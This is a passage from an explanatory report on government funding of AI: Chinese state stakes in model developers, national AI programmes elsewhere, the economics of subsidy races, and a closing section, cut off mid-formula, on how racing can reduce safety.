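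### What control the state gets in return

The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese state investments often come with rights over company decisions, which can include a board seat or a contractual veto. The state can also take a special management share, a Chinese form of golden share. This is usually a stake of about 1% in an important subsidiary, but it gives the state far more influence than 1% of the votes would. In 2021, for example, a state-backed entity bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

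The state and the Communist Party can also influence companies without owning shares in them. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate the activities of party organisations, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. A branch gives the party a presence inside the company but not a vote on its board. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and assist the state's intelligence work.

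The Chinese government can make demands even on AI companies it has never funded, so state shareholding is a poor guide to a Chinese company's independence. A stake also gives the government information and a say in ordinary business matters, such as where the company builds or whom it hires.

In a field experiment cited by Cheng and colleagues, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) found that Chinese firms often resist investors linked to the state because such investors tend to interfere in management. Firms that can choose will therefore prefer private money, which may be one reason government funds end up with weaker firms.

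### State holdings in model companies

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known model developers, has recently taken a lot of state money. It raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors in its second funding round in October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. State investors supplied about 27% of this, up from 2% in the first round. They included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and CICC. CICC's comparisons of Chinese and American spending therefore come from a firm with a financial interest in the industry.

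The state still owns only a small share of DeepSeek. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which draws on company registration records, the partnership that pooled the second-round money holds 17.3% of the company. If state investors own 27% of that partnership, they hold about 4.7% of DeepSeek. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Eastmoney lists the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT as industrial rather than state investors, although both have large state shareholders.

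The terms of DeepSeek's first funding round may matter more than the percentages. Investors had to put their money into an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, give up their voting rights, and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Only the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund was exempt, though it invested 1 billion yuan, a tenth of what the technology company Tencent put in. This suggests that the fund wanted something other than a financial return.

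Local government funds compete to invest in AI companies such as Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports that state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Beijing had invested in the company since March of that year, before Shanghai's funds joined them in July. Zhipu has since sold shares to the public, so those investments do not show who owns it now.

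### What the support has achieved

Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms with government investment increased their number of software products by around 500% between the investment and the end of 2023, a faster rate than at privately backed firms. But the privately backed firms started with three times as many products and still had more at the end, so they may have added more products despite growing at a slower rate. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality.

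The money also may not have caused the growth. Fund managers may have chosen firms that were about to grow anyway, and the commercial databases behind the study tend to overrepresent successful deals. Beraja and colleagues say that judging whether the innovation was worth the cost requires more evidence.

There is stronger evidence that **government contracts** have produced innovation, at least in facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), three of the same economists, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, studied contracts between Chinese police agencies and facial-recognition firms. A firm that works for the police can train its software on their surveillance video, and some agencies have many more cameras than others. The researchers compared firms' output before and after they won these contracts. Firms that worked for agencies with many cameras went on to develop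 substantially more commercial software than firms that worked for agencies with few. Since both groups had won police contracts, this suggests that the extra software came from access to more data rather than from the money or prestige of a contract.

This is hard to apply to today's model developers. Companies building facial-recognition systems need data like police video, which they could hardly have collected themselves. Language models learn mostly from text and computer code, much of which is available without a government contract. State data could still help with specialised products, such as models for hospitals or courts.

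**Direct subsidies** have a worse record. In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Branstetter, Li and Ren examined subsidies to companies listed on China's stock markets from 2007 to 2018. They found little sign that the money went to more productive firms, or that firms became more productive after receiving it. This held even for subsidies meant for research and new equipment. The study gives serious reason to doubt that officials can pick winners, but it doesn't cover nearly all of today's leading model developers, which were too new or not yet listed. It also measures productivity, while a government may subsidise an inefficient chip factory for security reasons.

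Moving from subsidies to shares may have improved results. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer new firms appeared in the cities most affected by the 2014 reform, but those firms had more capital. Patents from these cities also received more citations from other researchers. The number of patents granted rose too, but that result disappeared once the team accounted for differing provincial trends.

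China's models have come close to American ones. BOFIT reported in August 2026 that Epoch AI estimated the gap at about seven months, and that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese.

Guidance funds have probably contributed only a little to China's gains in AI. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, its money came from Liang's hedge fund, and no state fund had yet invested. The large technology companies also spend more than the national AI fund can. Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as the fund's entire capital.

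There has also been waste. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that investors worried about a bubble point to roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that have dissolved or deregistered in two years. But that would be less than 6% of the 1.4 million firms that Beraja and colleagues counted, and many of those firms probably had little to do with AI.

The state has spent the most on chips, but China still doesn't have enough of them. According to BOFIT, foreign export controls have made computing power scarce. CXMT and YMTC, two memory-chip makers funded in part by the national chip funds, have gained market share, but partly because their larger foreign rivals turned to making memory for AI servers. In the first seven months of 2026, China imported $362 billion worth of chips and similar components, 58% more than a year earlier. Most of the increase came from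 higher prices, but the number of chips also rose by about 8%, so Chinese factories are not yet growing fast enough to reduce the country's need for foreign chips.

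## What can other countries buy with their national AI programmes?

Most countries outside the United States and China can afford stakes in young companies, computing power and models adapted to their own languages, but not a lasting place among the developers of the most capable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a review of national programmes by two University of Surrey researchers, finds no third state credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. The programmes pay for very different things, so the size of a budget is a poor guide to how much control it brings.

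| Programme | What the public money mainly buys | Public money committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | small stakes in start-ups, and computing time for them | £500 million, plus £140 million in the October 2026 Budget |
| EU AI factories | supercomputers and help for their users | €2.6 billion |
| EU AI gigafactories | computing time at sites that companies build | up to €10 billion, mostly not yet guaranteed |
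| Japan's 2024 computing subsidies | data centres of five Japanese companies | up to 72.5 billion yen (about $470 million) |
| Canada's 2024 computing package | supercomputers, and computing for companies | C$2 billion (about US$1.5 billion) |
| IndiaAI Mission, from 2024 | computing power and national models | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years |
| South Korea's national model project, from 2025 | support for five teams of domestic developers | 530 billion won (about $390 million) |

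These are commitments, and governments publish much less about what they have actually spent.

### Shares in start-ups

Britain's fund made its first investments in April 2026. It aims for a "sovereign edge" by investing in fields where British companies could become indispensable to others, such as efficient computing and AI for science. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the fund's strategy paper, rejects the idea that Britain must be self-sufficient in every layer of the industry. The fund invests up to £10 million at a time, alongside private investors. It can also offer things that a private fund can't, such as free time on public supercomputers and work visas within one working day.

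The fund has probably spent only a small part of its money. The technology ministry, DSIT, treats individual amounts as commercially sensitive, but its *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026) puts the typical stake at £1 million to £10 million. By the end of July the fund had bought shares in five companies and helped six others, mainly with computing time, according to the UK Government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. In November it invested in at least three more: the chip designer Fractile, the defence company Agon and Potential Sciences, the subject of the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). If all eight investments were typical, they cost between £8 million and £80 million in total, or at most 16% of the original fund. This estimate leaves out grants and any deals between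 August and October.

Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, expected the October Budget to add £60 million, but the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) later put the increase at £140 million. According to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, the fund also plans to spend up to $215 million, about a third of its original size, on a programme of strategic assets. That programme still needed approval when the fund announced it.

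Stakes of this size give the state very little control. Agon's latest funding round valued the company at $450 million, so £10 million (about $13.5 million) would buy 3% of it. Fractile's round valued it at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), so the same sum would buy less than 0.2%. The state's total share of Fractile is larger because the government-owned British Business Bank also invested. CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, invested in Fractile too.

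A small shareholder usually can't prevent a foreign takeover, and Europe has lost promising AI companies to such takeovers. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought, and Silo, a Finnish developer that used publicly funded supercomputers before AMD bought it.

The British fund may get more for its money by offering computing time. Six start-ups received access to the national supercomputers in April, and some gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments, according to IFA Magazine's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. This lets the fund see which companies do well before it buys any shares.

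### Computing power

A government that buys computing power can share it among many companies, and the machines stay useful if one of those companies fails. But American companies usually design the chips. Britain's most powerful computer, Isambard-AI, runs on 5,400 Nvidia chips, according to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*.

The European Union has two programmes of this kind. Its AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where researchers and small companies can get computing time and free advice. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, counts 19 of them in 16 countries.

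The planned gigafactories would be far larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips. Colossus 2, a single American site owned by the developer SpaceXAI, already has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

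The gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion, with about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that rate, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion to $30 billion, so the budget looks large enough. However, Open Future reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, which member states are expected to match. Any further EU money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states had not agreed on that budget when bidding opened.

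Under the plan in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), groups of companies and other investors raise the capital and build the sites, while the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time. Having a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the builders to borrow. In return, the public gets access for the length of the contract but doesn't own the sites, and the builders must find other customers for the remaining capacity.

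The programme had not chosen any builders by the end of November 2026, so it had paid none. Bidding was due to close on November 12, but in October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is only weak evidence that companies aren't interested, because bidders often wait until the last few days. A later delay is more revealing. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the organisers moved the deadline for one of the call's two parts to February 4, 2027 because member states needed time to get the money through their national budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) then reported another extension, to December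 30, presumably for the other part. The winners have 18 months to begin operating, so some sites may not open until late 2028.

The chips will still be largely American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. An American export ban could stop new chips from arriving, but it could not easily disable those Europe had already installed.

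National governments buy computing power too. Germany and the EU shared the roughly €500 million cost of JUPITER, one of Europe's largest supercomputers. Japan's economy ministry instead offered five Japanese companies subsidies in 2024 to expand their own data centres. Canada promised Cohere, a model developer in Toronto, up to C$240 million to buy computing power at a new Canadian data centre. CoreWeave, an American company, was to run the data centre and so would receive some of that money.

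Canada's arrangement is common. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, which found that about 70% of the national projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of these partners were American.

### National models

Governments that want a model of their own can back a private developer or pay a public laboratory to build one. France has taken the first route with Mistral, whose shareholders include the state investment bank Bpifrance. The French state can help Mistral raise money, but it can't make people prefer its chatbot. Although Mistral has won some business customers, Tan and colleagues report that its chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market.

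South Korea has spread its support more widely. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and Naver, and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages. By Stanford HAI's count, only the United States and China had more notable models than South Korea in 2025. But the 50 highest-ranked models in CNAS's index are all American or Chinese.

India puts more weight on usefulness at home. The government supports Sarvam, which trains models on Indian languages for work in health and education. If the best American model handles Tamil or Marathi badly, a model like this can still be useful even if it is weaker overall.

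Public laboratories have had more trouble finding users. Tan and colleagues name Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra as examples of publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. They blame heavy bureaucracy, fear of copyright lawsuits, and a lack of product skills and risk capital. A cheaper approach is to train an existing open-weight model further on national data, which Woodward and Rogoyski say costs less than $10 million per model.

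### A place in a foreign supply chain

Some governments pay to become useful to the foreign companies that lead the industry. Kenya, for example, offers geothermal electricity to foreign partners that build data centres there. This brings in investment but little bargaining power, because many other countries can also offer sites and electricity.

Chipmaking offers a stronger position, since even the United States and China rely on a handful of foreign suppliers for the most advanced equipment. Britain hopes to gain such a position through Fractile and OLIX, two young chip designers in which its fund owns shares. "Countries that build chips will build leverage," the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said when the fund invested in OLIX. Britain would have leverage only if customers found these chips hard to replace, and OLIX was two years old at the time. A company that only designs chips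 also depends on a manufacturer, usually TSMC.

### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have far more money and spend it both at home and abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate and has also invested in OpenAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in Anthropic.

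The United Arab Emirates has developed the Falcon family of open-weight models and agreed with the United States on plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, equal to about a sixth of the current power capacity of all the world's AI data centres. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to build 2.2 gigawatts of data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 1-gigawatt site at about $40 billion. At that rate, the Emirati campus would cost about $200 billion and the Saudi sites about $88 billion. Saudi Arabia plans to invest over $100 billion, so its target is consistent with its planned spending.

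These investments give the Gulf states influence. American developers that need huge amounts of capital have a reason to keep their Gulf shareholders happy and to speak up for them in Washington. The Emirates have also gained influence elsewhere, for instance by financing a supercomputer in India.

The Gulf states have overcome the shortage of capital that stops most countries, but they still depend on American export licences. To get its campus, the Emirates had to accept American conditions on exports and limits on cooperation with China. A minority stake in OpenAI carries no right to buy Nvidia chips, and the American government can refuse a country a licence whatever its funds own.

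### How long a fixed budget lasts

The rising cost of training is the main obstacle for other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020.

Suppose a government sets up a fund that could pay for exactly one leading training run today, and costs grow 2.5 times a year. After one year the fund covers 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of a leading run. After two years it covers 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16%. Slower growth delays the problem but doesn't remove it:

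| Yearly growth in cost | Share of a leading run covered after one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.5 times | 29% | 8% | 2% |

Keeping up would cost more than the table suggests. If the government paid for a new leading run every year, the first three runs would cost 1 + 2.5 + 6.25 = 9.75 times the original sum at the middle growth rate.

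Woodward and Rogoyski cite forecasts that a leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. The original £500 million in Britain's fund, or about $675 million, would cover between 23% and 68% of that, although the government never meant the fund to pay for a frontier model.

Epoch AI's estimates count only the final training run's energy and its share of the hardware cost. A new developer would also have to pay researchers and run many experiments, and might have to buy a whole cluster before starting. But growth may slow as developers run short of electricity, capital and data.

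Meanwhile, older capabilities get cheaper, so a determined government can always afford a model somewhat behind the leading ones. Better training methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two years, even if chips did not improve. After two years, the fund in the example could pay for only 16% of a new leading run, but it could pay for eight models as good as the one it could have bought at the start.

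Newcomers also start with a small share of compute. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to the same CNAS index. Stan reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute. Even if the EU held all of the remaining 10%, doubling its compute would raise its share to only about 18%, assuming the United States and China built nothing in the meantime.

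### Who gains from a subsidy for using AI?

A government can help companies use AI models, as Shanghai does with its vouchers, instead of paying for the models themselves. The risk is that the developer raises its price and takes the benefit. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk with a mathematical model of three firms over two periods. An established developer sells access to its AI model to a second firm, the deployer, which adapts it into a product for its own customers. In the second period, a rival developer enters the market and the deployer can switch to it.

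The established developer makes two choices. It sets a high or low fee for each use, and it decides how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and legal freedom to give the deployer. Openness makes its AI model easier to adapt, but some of what the deployer learns from it will also help with the rival's. The deployer's experience has the opposite effect, because much of it applies only to the model it already uses. The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable this experience is:

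- If experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the deployer anyway. It charges the high fee and is fully open, to earn as much as it can in the first period.
- If experience matters somewhat more, the developer tries to keep the deployer. It still charges the high fee but holds back information that would help the rival.
- If experience matters a great deal, the developer charges the low fee and is more open. The deployer then uses the model heavily and has good reason to stay.

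If the government pays part of the fee, the deployer uses the model more, which makes a high fee more profitable for the developer. Near the boundary between the second and third strategies, the subsidy can make the developer switch from the low fee to the high one. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a subsidy of 0.5 per use leads the developer to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 per use after the subsidy, more than twice what it paid before, and the developer is also less open. The deployer and its customers lose, the developer gains, and total welfare falls even before counting the government's spending.

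Near the boundary between the first and second strategies, a small subsidy can persuade the developer to become fully open while the fee stays the same. Both developers, the deployer and the customers then gain, though the paper does not show that these gains exceed the cost to the taxpayer.

Xu and colleagues count the developers' profits as part of welfare. A country that buys its AI from abroad would have more reason to worry, because the profits a foreign developer gains from the subsidy leave the country.

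The argument is theoretical and assumes only two possible fees and a single deployer. It covers payments for each use of a model, so it doesn't directly apply to Europe's AI factories or Japan's data-centre subsidies. Still, it suggests that a government should watch both the fee and the model's openness, since a developer limited on one can adjust the other. Xu and colleagues did not test whether conditions on both would work.

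### Selected layers or a shared developer

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states should aim to control a few layers well. Their first priority is inference, which means nationally controlled data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Independent testing and trained staff would add tens of millions a year. This would protect a country against a sudden loss of access to foreign models, such as the one that followed an American order in June 2026.

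The fallback in this plan may not be good enough. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. A country with only the weaker kind of model could still automate much routine cyber defence, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but it might face attackers with better tools.

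Tan and colleagues argue that middle-sized countries could do better by pooling their efforts, and they use Airbus as an example. In the late 1960s several European countries had aircraft makers too small to compete with Boeing. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, combined their work in one company, with governments providing finance and promising orders. Each country specialised, with Britain making wings and Spain making tail sections.

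The AI version would join national laboratories and companies such as Mistral and Cohere in a single public-private developer. This developer would train the main models centrally and sell them through one service. Each member country would then adapt the models to its language and run them in its own data centres. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with four laboratories rather than twenty, because a large consortium would struggle to make decisions as quickly as a private company.

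Pooling money helps only for a short time if training costs keep growing quickly. Suppose ten countries each contribute enough to pay for one leading training run today. If costs grow 2.5 times a year, their combined fund would cover 1.6 runs after two years and 0.64 after three, so they could pay for a leading run for about two and a half years. After that, the company would need large sales or ever larger contributions. Large sales would be harder to sustain than they were for Airbus, because an AI model can fall behind within months, while an aircraft design could sell for decades.

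The gigafactories are the closest test of whether European governments can pool their efforts, and the early signs are poor. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed up. But the plan spreads seven sites across at least seven countries instead of building one that could rival the largest American sites, and it has already had to wait for national budgets.

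The two proposals differ more in their later stages than in their early ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also favour some regional pooling, and Tan and colleagues want their shared company to start by building demand for existing open models rather than by training a $2 billion model. Building that demand requires the computing capacity and skilled staff that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. The main disagreement is over whether governments should later pay for a frontier model of their own. That would make sense only if the shared company had by then won enough customers to pay for the next one.

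## Do governments answer one another's subsidies, and who gains if they do?

Large governments often subsidise a product soon after a rival has done so, but this does not show that one subsidy caused the next. The evidence that they respond to foreign subsidies with import duties is stronger. If two states match each other's subsidies, the likely winners are the companies, their suppliers, and customers in other countries. Both states can lose unless a domestic supplier improves each state's security enough to justify the cost.

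### How a subsidy can shift profits

In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer described a situation in which a country could gain from subsidizing exports, even though the subsidy looks like a gift from its taxpayers to foreign customers. Two companies from different countries sell the same product in a third country. They have no other competitors, so both earn high profits, and a subsidy can shift some of the foreign company's profit to the domestic one.

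Suppose the product costs nothing to make, and its price is 12 minus the number of units the two companies make in total. Without subsidies, each company does best by making 4 units, so the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now one government pays its company 3 per unit. The company expands to 6 units, and the rival, which can see that the subsidy makes this worthwhile, cuts back to 3. The price falls to 3. The subsidised company earns 18 from customers, up from 16, and the rival's profit drops from 16 to 9. The subsidy also costs 18, but that money only moves from the country's taxpayers to its company.

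The country gains only because the rival cuts its output. If the rival had kept making 4 units, the subsidised company would have made 5.5 and earned just 13.75 from customers, so the policy would have left its country worse off.

The argument rests on several assumptions, and some fit AI better than others:

- Only a few companies can sell the product. This is largely true of advanced AI chips, but less so of models, because open-weight models give customers a cheap alternative.
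- The companies compete by deciding how much to produce. If they compete on price, a government may do better to tax exports than to subsidise them, as Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986. AI developers set prices, but they also have to arrange computing capacity years ahead, so they fall somewhere in between.
- The profits stay in the country that pays. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns part of Anthropic, so some of the profit from an American subsidy to Anthropic would go to Qatar.
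- The government understands the market, commits itself before the companies choose their output, and faces no response from the other government.

Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, had already applied similar reasoning to research subsidies. That version is closer to the case of AI, since a developer has to pay for research and training before it has a model to sell.

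### When both governments pay

The last assumption matters most in a funding race. Take two states that can each pay a subsidy costing 10. If only one pays, 15 of profit moves to its company from the other state's company. The results for states A and B are:

| | B does not pay | B pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A does not pay | 0 for each | −15 for A, +5 for B |
| A pays | +5 for A, −15 for B | −10 for each |

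If B does not pay, A is better off paying, because it gains 5 instead of 0. If B pays, A is still better off paying, because it loses 10 instead of 15. B is in the same position, so both pay. In this prisoner's dilemma, the two shifts of profit cancel out, and each state ends up 10 worse off than if neither had paid.

The table leaves out the gain to customers. In the earlier example, if both governments pay 3 per unit, each company makes 5 units and the price falls from 4 to 2. Each country's net income drops from 16 to 10, a combined loss of 12, but customers gain 18. A country without AI companies could therefore benefit from other countries' funding race by getting cheaper models.

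This happens only if the subsidies increase supply. When chips are scarce and two governments help their companies buy more, the subsidies may mostly raise prices, and the money goes to chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC.

### What a security motive changes

Governments also subsidise AI companies because they want a supplier that a foreign state cannot cut off. Let *v* be the value of having one, and assume that only a subsidy secures it. Each state gets 0 if neither pays and *v* − 10 if both pay, so both are better off with the subsidies when *v* is greater than 10. At *v* = 14, each gains 4, and an agreement to ban the subsidies would hurt them both. At *v* = 6, each state still pays, even though both lose 4.

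This assumes that one state can become more secure without making the other less so. That holds for a reliable supply of chips for hospitals and power grids, but not for a military lead. If getting a supplier gains a state *v* and loses the other state *v*, the two values cancel out when both pay, and each is left with −10, however large *v* is. Officials also have a reason to overstate *v*, since nobody can measure it and a high value justifies almost any subsidy.

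In these examples neither state is responding to the other, because each would pay the subsidy whatever the other did. That changes if the subsidy still costs 10 but moves only 8 of profit from one state to the other. Suppose also that each state already has a domestic supplier, which it would lose only if the other state paid and it did not. Losing the supplier would cost it 6. A state that pays first loses 2, so neither wants to start. But if one state pays, the other would lose 14 by doing nothing (8 in profit and 6 from losing its supplier) and only 10 by paying, so it would pay too. The states can avoid this race if each is confident that the other will not start.

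People disagree in the same way about whether states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. It argues that even a self-interested state has reason not to race, because racing increases the risks of AI and makes the rival more likely to race too.

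### How often one subsidy follows another

The best-known figure comes from Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They reported a 73.8% chance that when China, the European Union or the United States subsidises a product, another of the three will subsidise it within a year. The figure is a simple average of six pairs, using measures from 2021 to 2023, and the pairs differ a lot:

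| First to subsidise | Other government | Chance of a subsidy within a year | Chance of an import barrier within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | European Union | 93% | 68% |
| China | United States | 82% | 73% |
| European Union | China | 66% | 17% |
| European Union | United States | 72% | 46% |
| United States | China | 55% | 25% |
| United States | European Union | 74% | 61% |

China appears to respond to other governments' subsidies less than the others do. However, developing economies tend to publish their measures later, so the data may have missed some Chinese subsidies.

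These percentages mean little unless we know how often each government would have subsidised the product anyway. A government that ignored its rivals and subsidised a product at random times, on average four times every three years, would still "follow" a rival's subsidy within a year about 74% of the time.

If subsidies came at random, a 74% chance of one within a year would imply about a 49% chance within six months. The six pairs average just over 60% within six months, so subsidies cluster. Governments may be answering one another, but the same pattern would appear if they subsidised some products constantly and others rarely.

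*Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026), written for Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy, extended the record to 2009–2024. Between 2009 and 2016, roughly one-third to two-thirds of the three governments' subsidies came within a year of a foreign subsidy for the same product. After 2020, the share often exceeded 60–80%. Martín Espejo sees this increase as escalation.

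But governments also became more active in general. The same study counts about 1,100 selective measures a year from 2009 to 2019 and nearly 1,900 a year in 2022–2024. If subsidies came at random and half of them initially fell within a year of a foreign one, an increase of that size would raise the share to about 70% even if no government was responding to another. Martín Espejo also concludes that the three governments are not in a uniform subsidy race, because they combine subsidies with trade barriers and other rules in different ways.

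### Why following is not proof of answering

Governments can act at the same time because they are responding to the same event, rather than to one another. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, counted at least 305 measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in its first two months, including subsidies for green energy products. From their dates alone, many of these measures would look like responses to one another.

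Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, tried to separate governments' responses to one another from shocks that affected them all. They looked at changes in each country's measures for each product, and accounted for anything that affected a whole country, or a product everywhere, in a given year. Up to the period 2014–2020, governments added fewer measures for products that foreign exporters' governments already supported heavily. From 2015–2021 onwards, they added more for such products, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of retaliation.

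This result is fragile. When the researchers analyzed rich and poorer countries separately, they found no clear link after 2020 in either group. For measures with a security or supply-chain motive, where one would most expect retaliation, the link was positive but weaker after 2020 than before. The million or so observations also provide less evidence than that many independent ones would, because most countries face nearly the same foreign subsidies for a given product in a given year.

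*Geopoliticized Industrial Policy* (Lin and Zhu, 2025) examines which American companies receive federal subsidies, using about 2.5 million yearly records of larger companies from 2010 to 2021. Companies received a subsidy in about 0.35% of these records. They were more likely to receive one if they were in an industry targeted by China's "Made in China 2025" plan or in an area more exposed to Chinese imports. Companies in defence industries had no such advantage. Companies with lobbying connections to either party were also more likely to receive subsidies, so rivalry with China was not the only influence.

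The link with the Chinese plan could exist because the United States was responding to China, or because both governments favoured advanced manufacturing for their own reasons. The data include five years before China announced the plan in 2015 and end before the CHIPS Act.

All these studies provide much more evidence about chips than about AI models. The data on whether governments follow one another's subsidies match them by six-digit customs codes, which exist for processors and servers but not for access to a language model. Computing vouchers, defence contracts for models and state shareholdings in developers are hard to match this way. The data also record the number of measures rather than the amount of money, so a small grant can count as much as the Intel deal.

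For AI subsidies, governments' stated reasons are a better guide than timing to whether one government is responding to another. The CHIPS Act was fairly clearly a response to China, since its supporters justified it partly as a way to counter China's growing influence in advanced technology. But governments can also use subsidies to respond to other kinds of policy. American export controls limit what China can buy, which gives it strong reasons to fund its own chipmakers even if Washington ended all its grants.

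### Import duties as an answer

When a government puts a duty on a subsidised import, it is clearer what the government is responding to. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government must investigate before it imposes either a countervailing duty, which offsets a foreign subsidy, or an anti-dumping duty, which applies to goods that a company sells abroad at an unfairly low price.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial policy and retaliatory protection under the WTO*, linked Chinese companies to the investigations other countries opened against China from 2000 to 2016. They compared companies that exported the same product and faced the same investigation but received different amounts of subsidy. To make sure the subsidies were not a reaction to the duties, they measured subsidies over the three years before each case.

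More heavily subsidised products were more likely to face duties. Among companies under investigation, an extra subsidy worth 1% of output raised the duty by 0.26 percentage points. The higher duties cancelled 22% of the subsidies' benefit to companies' revenue growth, which is too little to deter subsidies. Unsubsidised companies also suffered if they exported the same product as a heavily subsidised company.

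Duties could work in much the same way against subsidised chips or servers. They work poorly against a subsidised AI model, because a customer who uses a model online brings nothing through customs. A government that wants to keep such a model out has to ban or restrict it, or subsidise a competitor.

### How a race can reduce safety

A race can also reduce safety if companies take fewer precautions in order to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a simple model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

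A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins safely when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. This would be worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is therefore attractive when

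*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* > *d* ÷ *e*.

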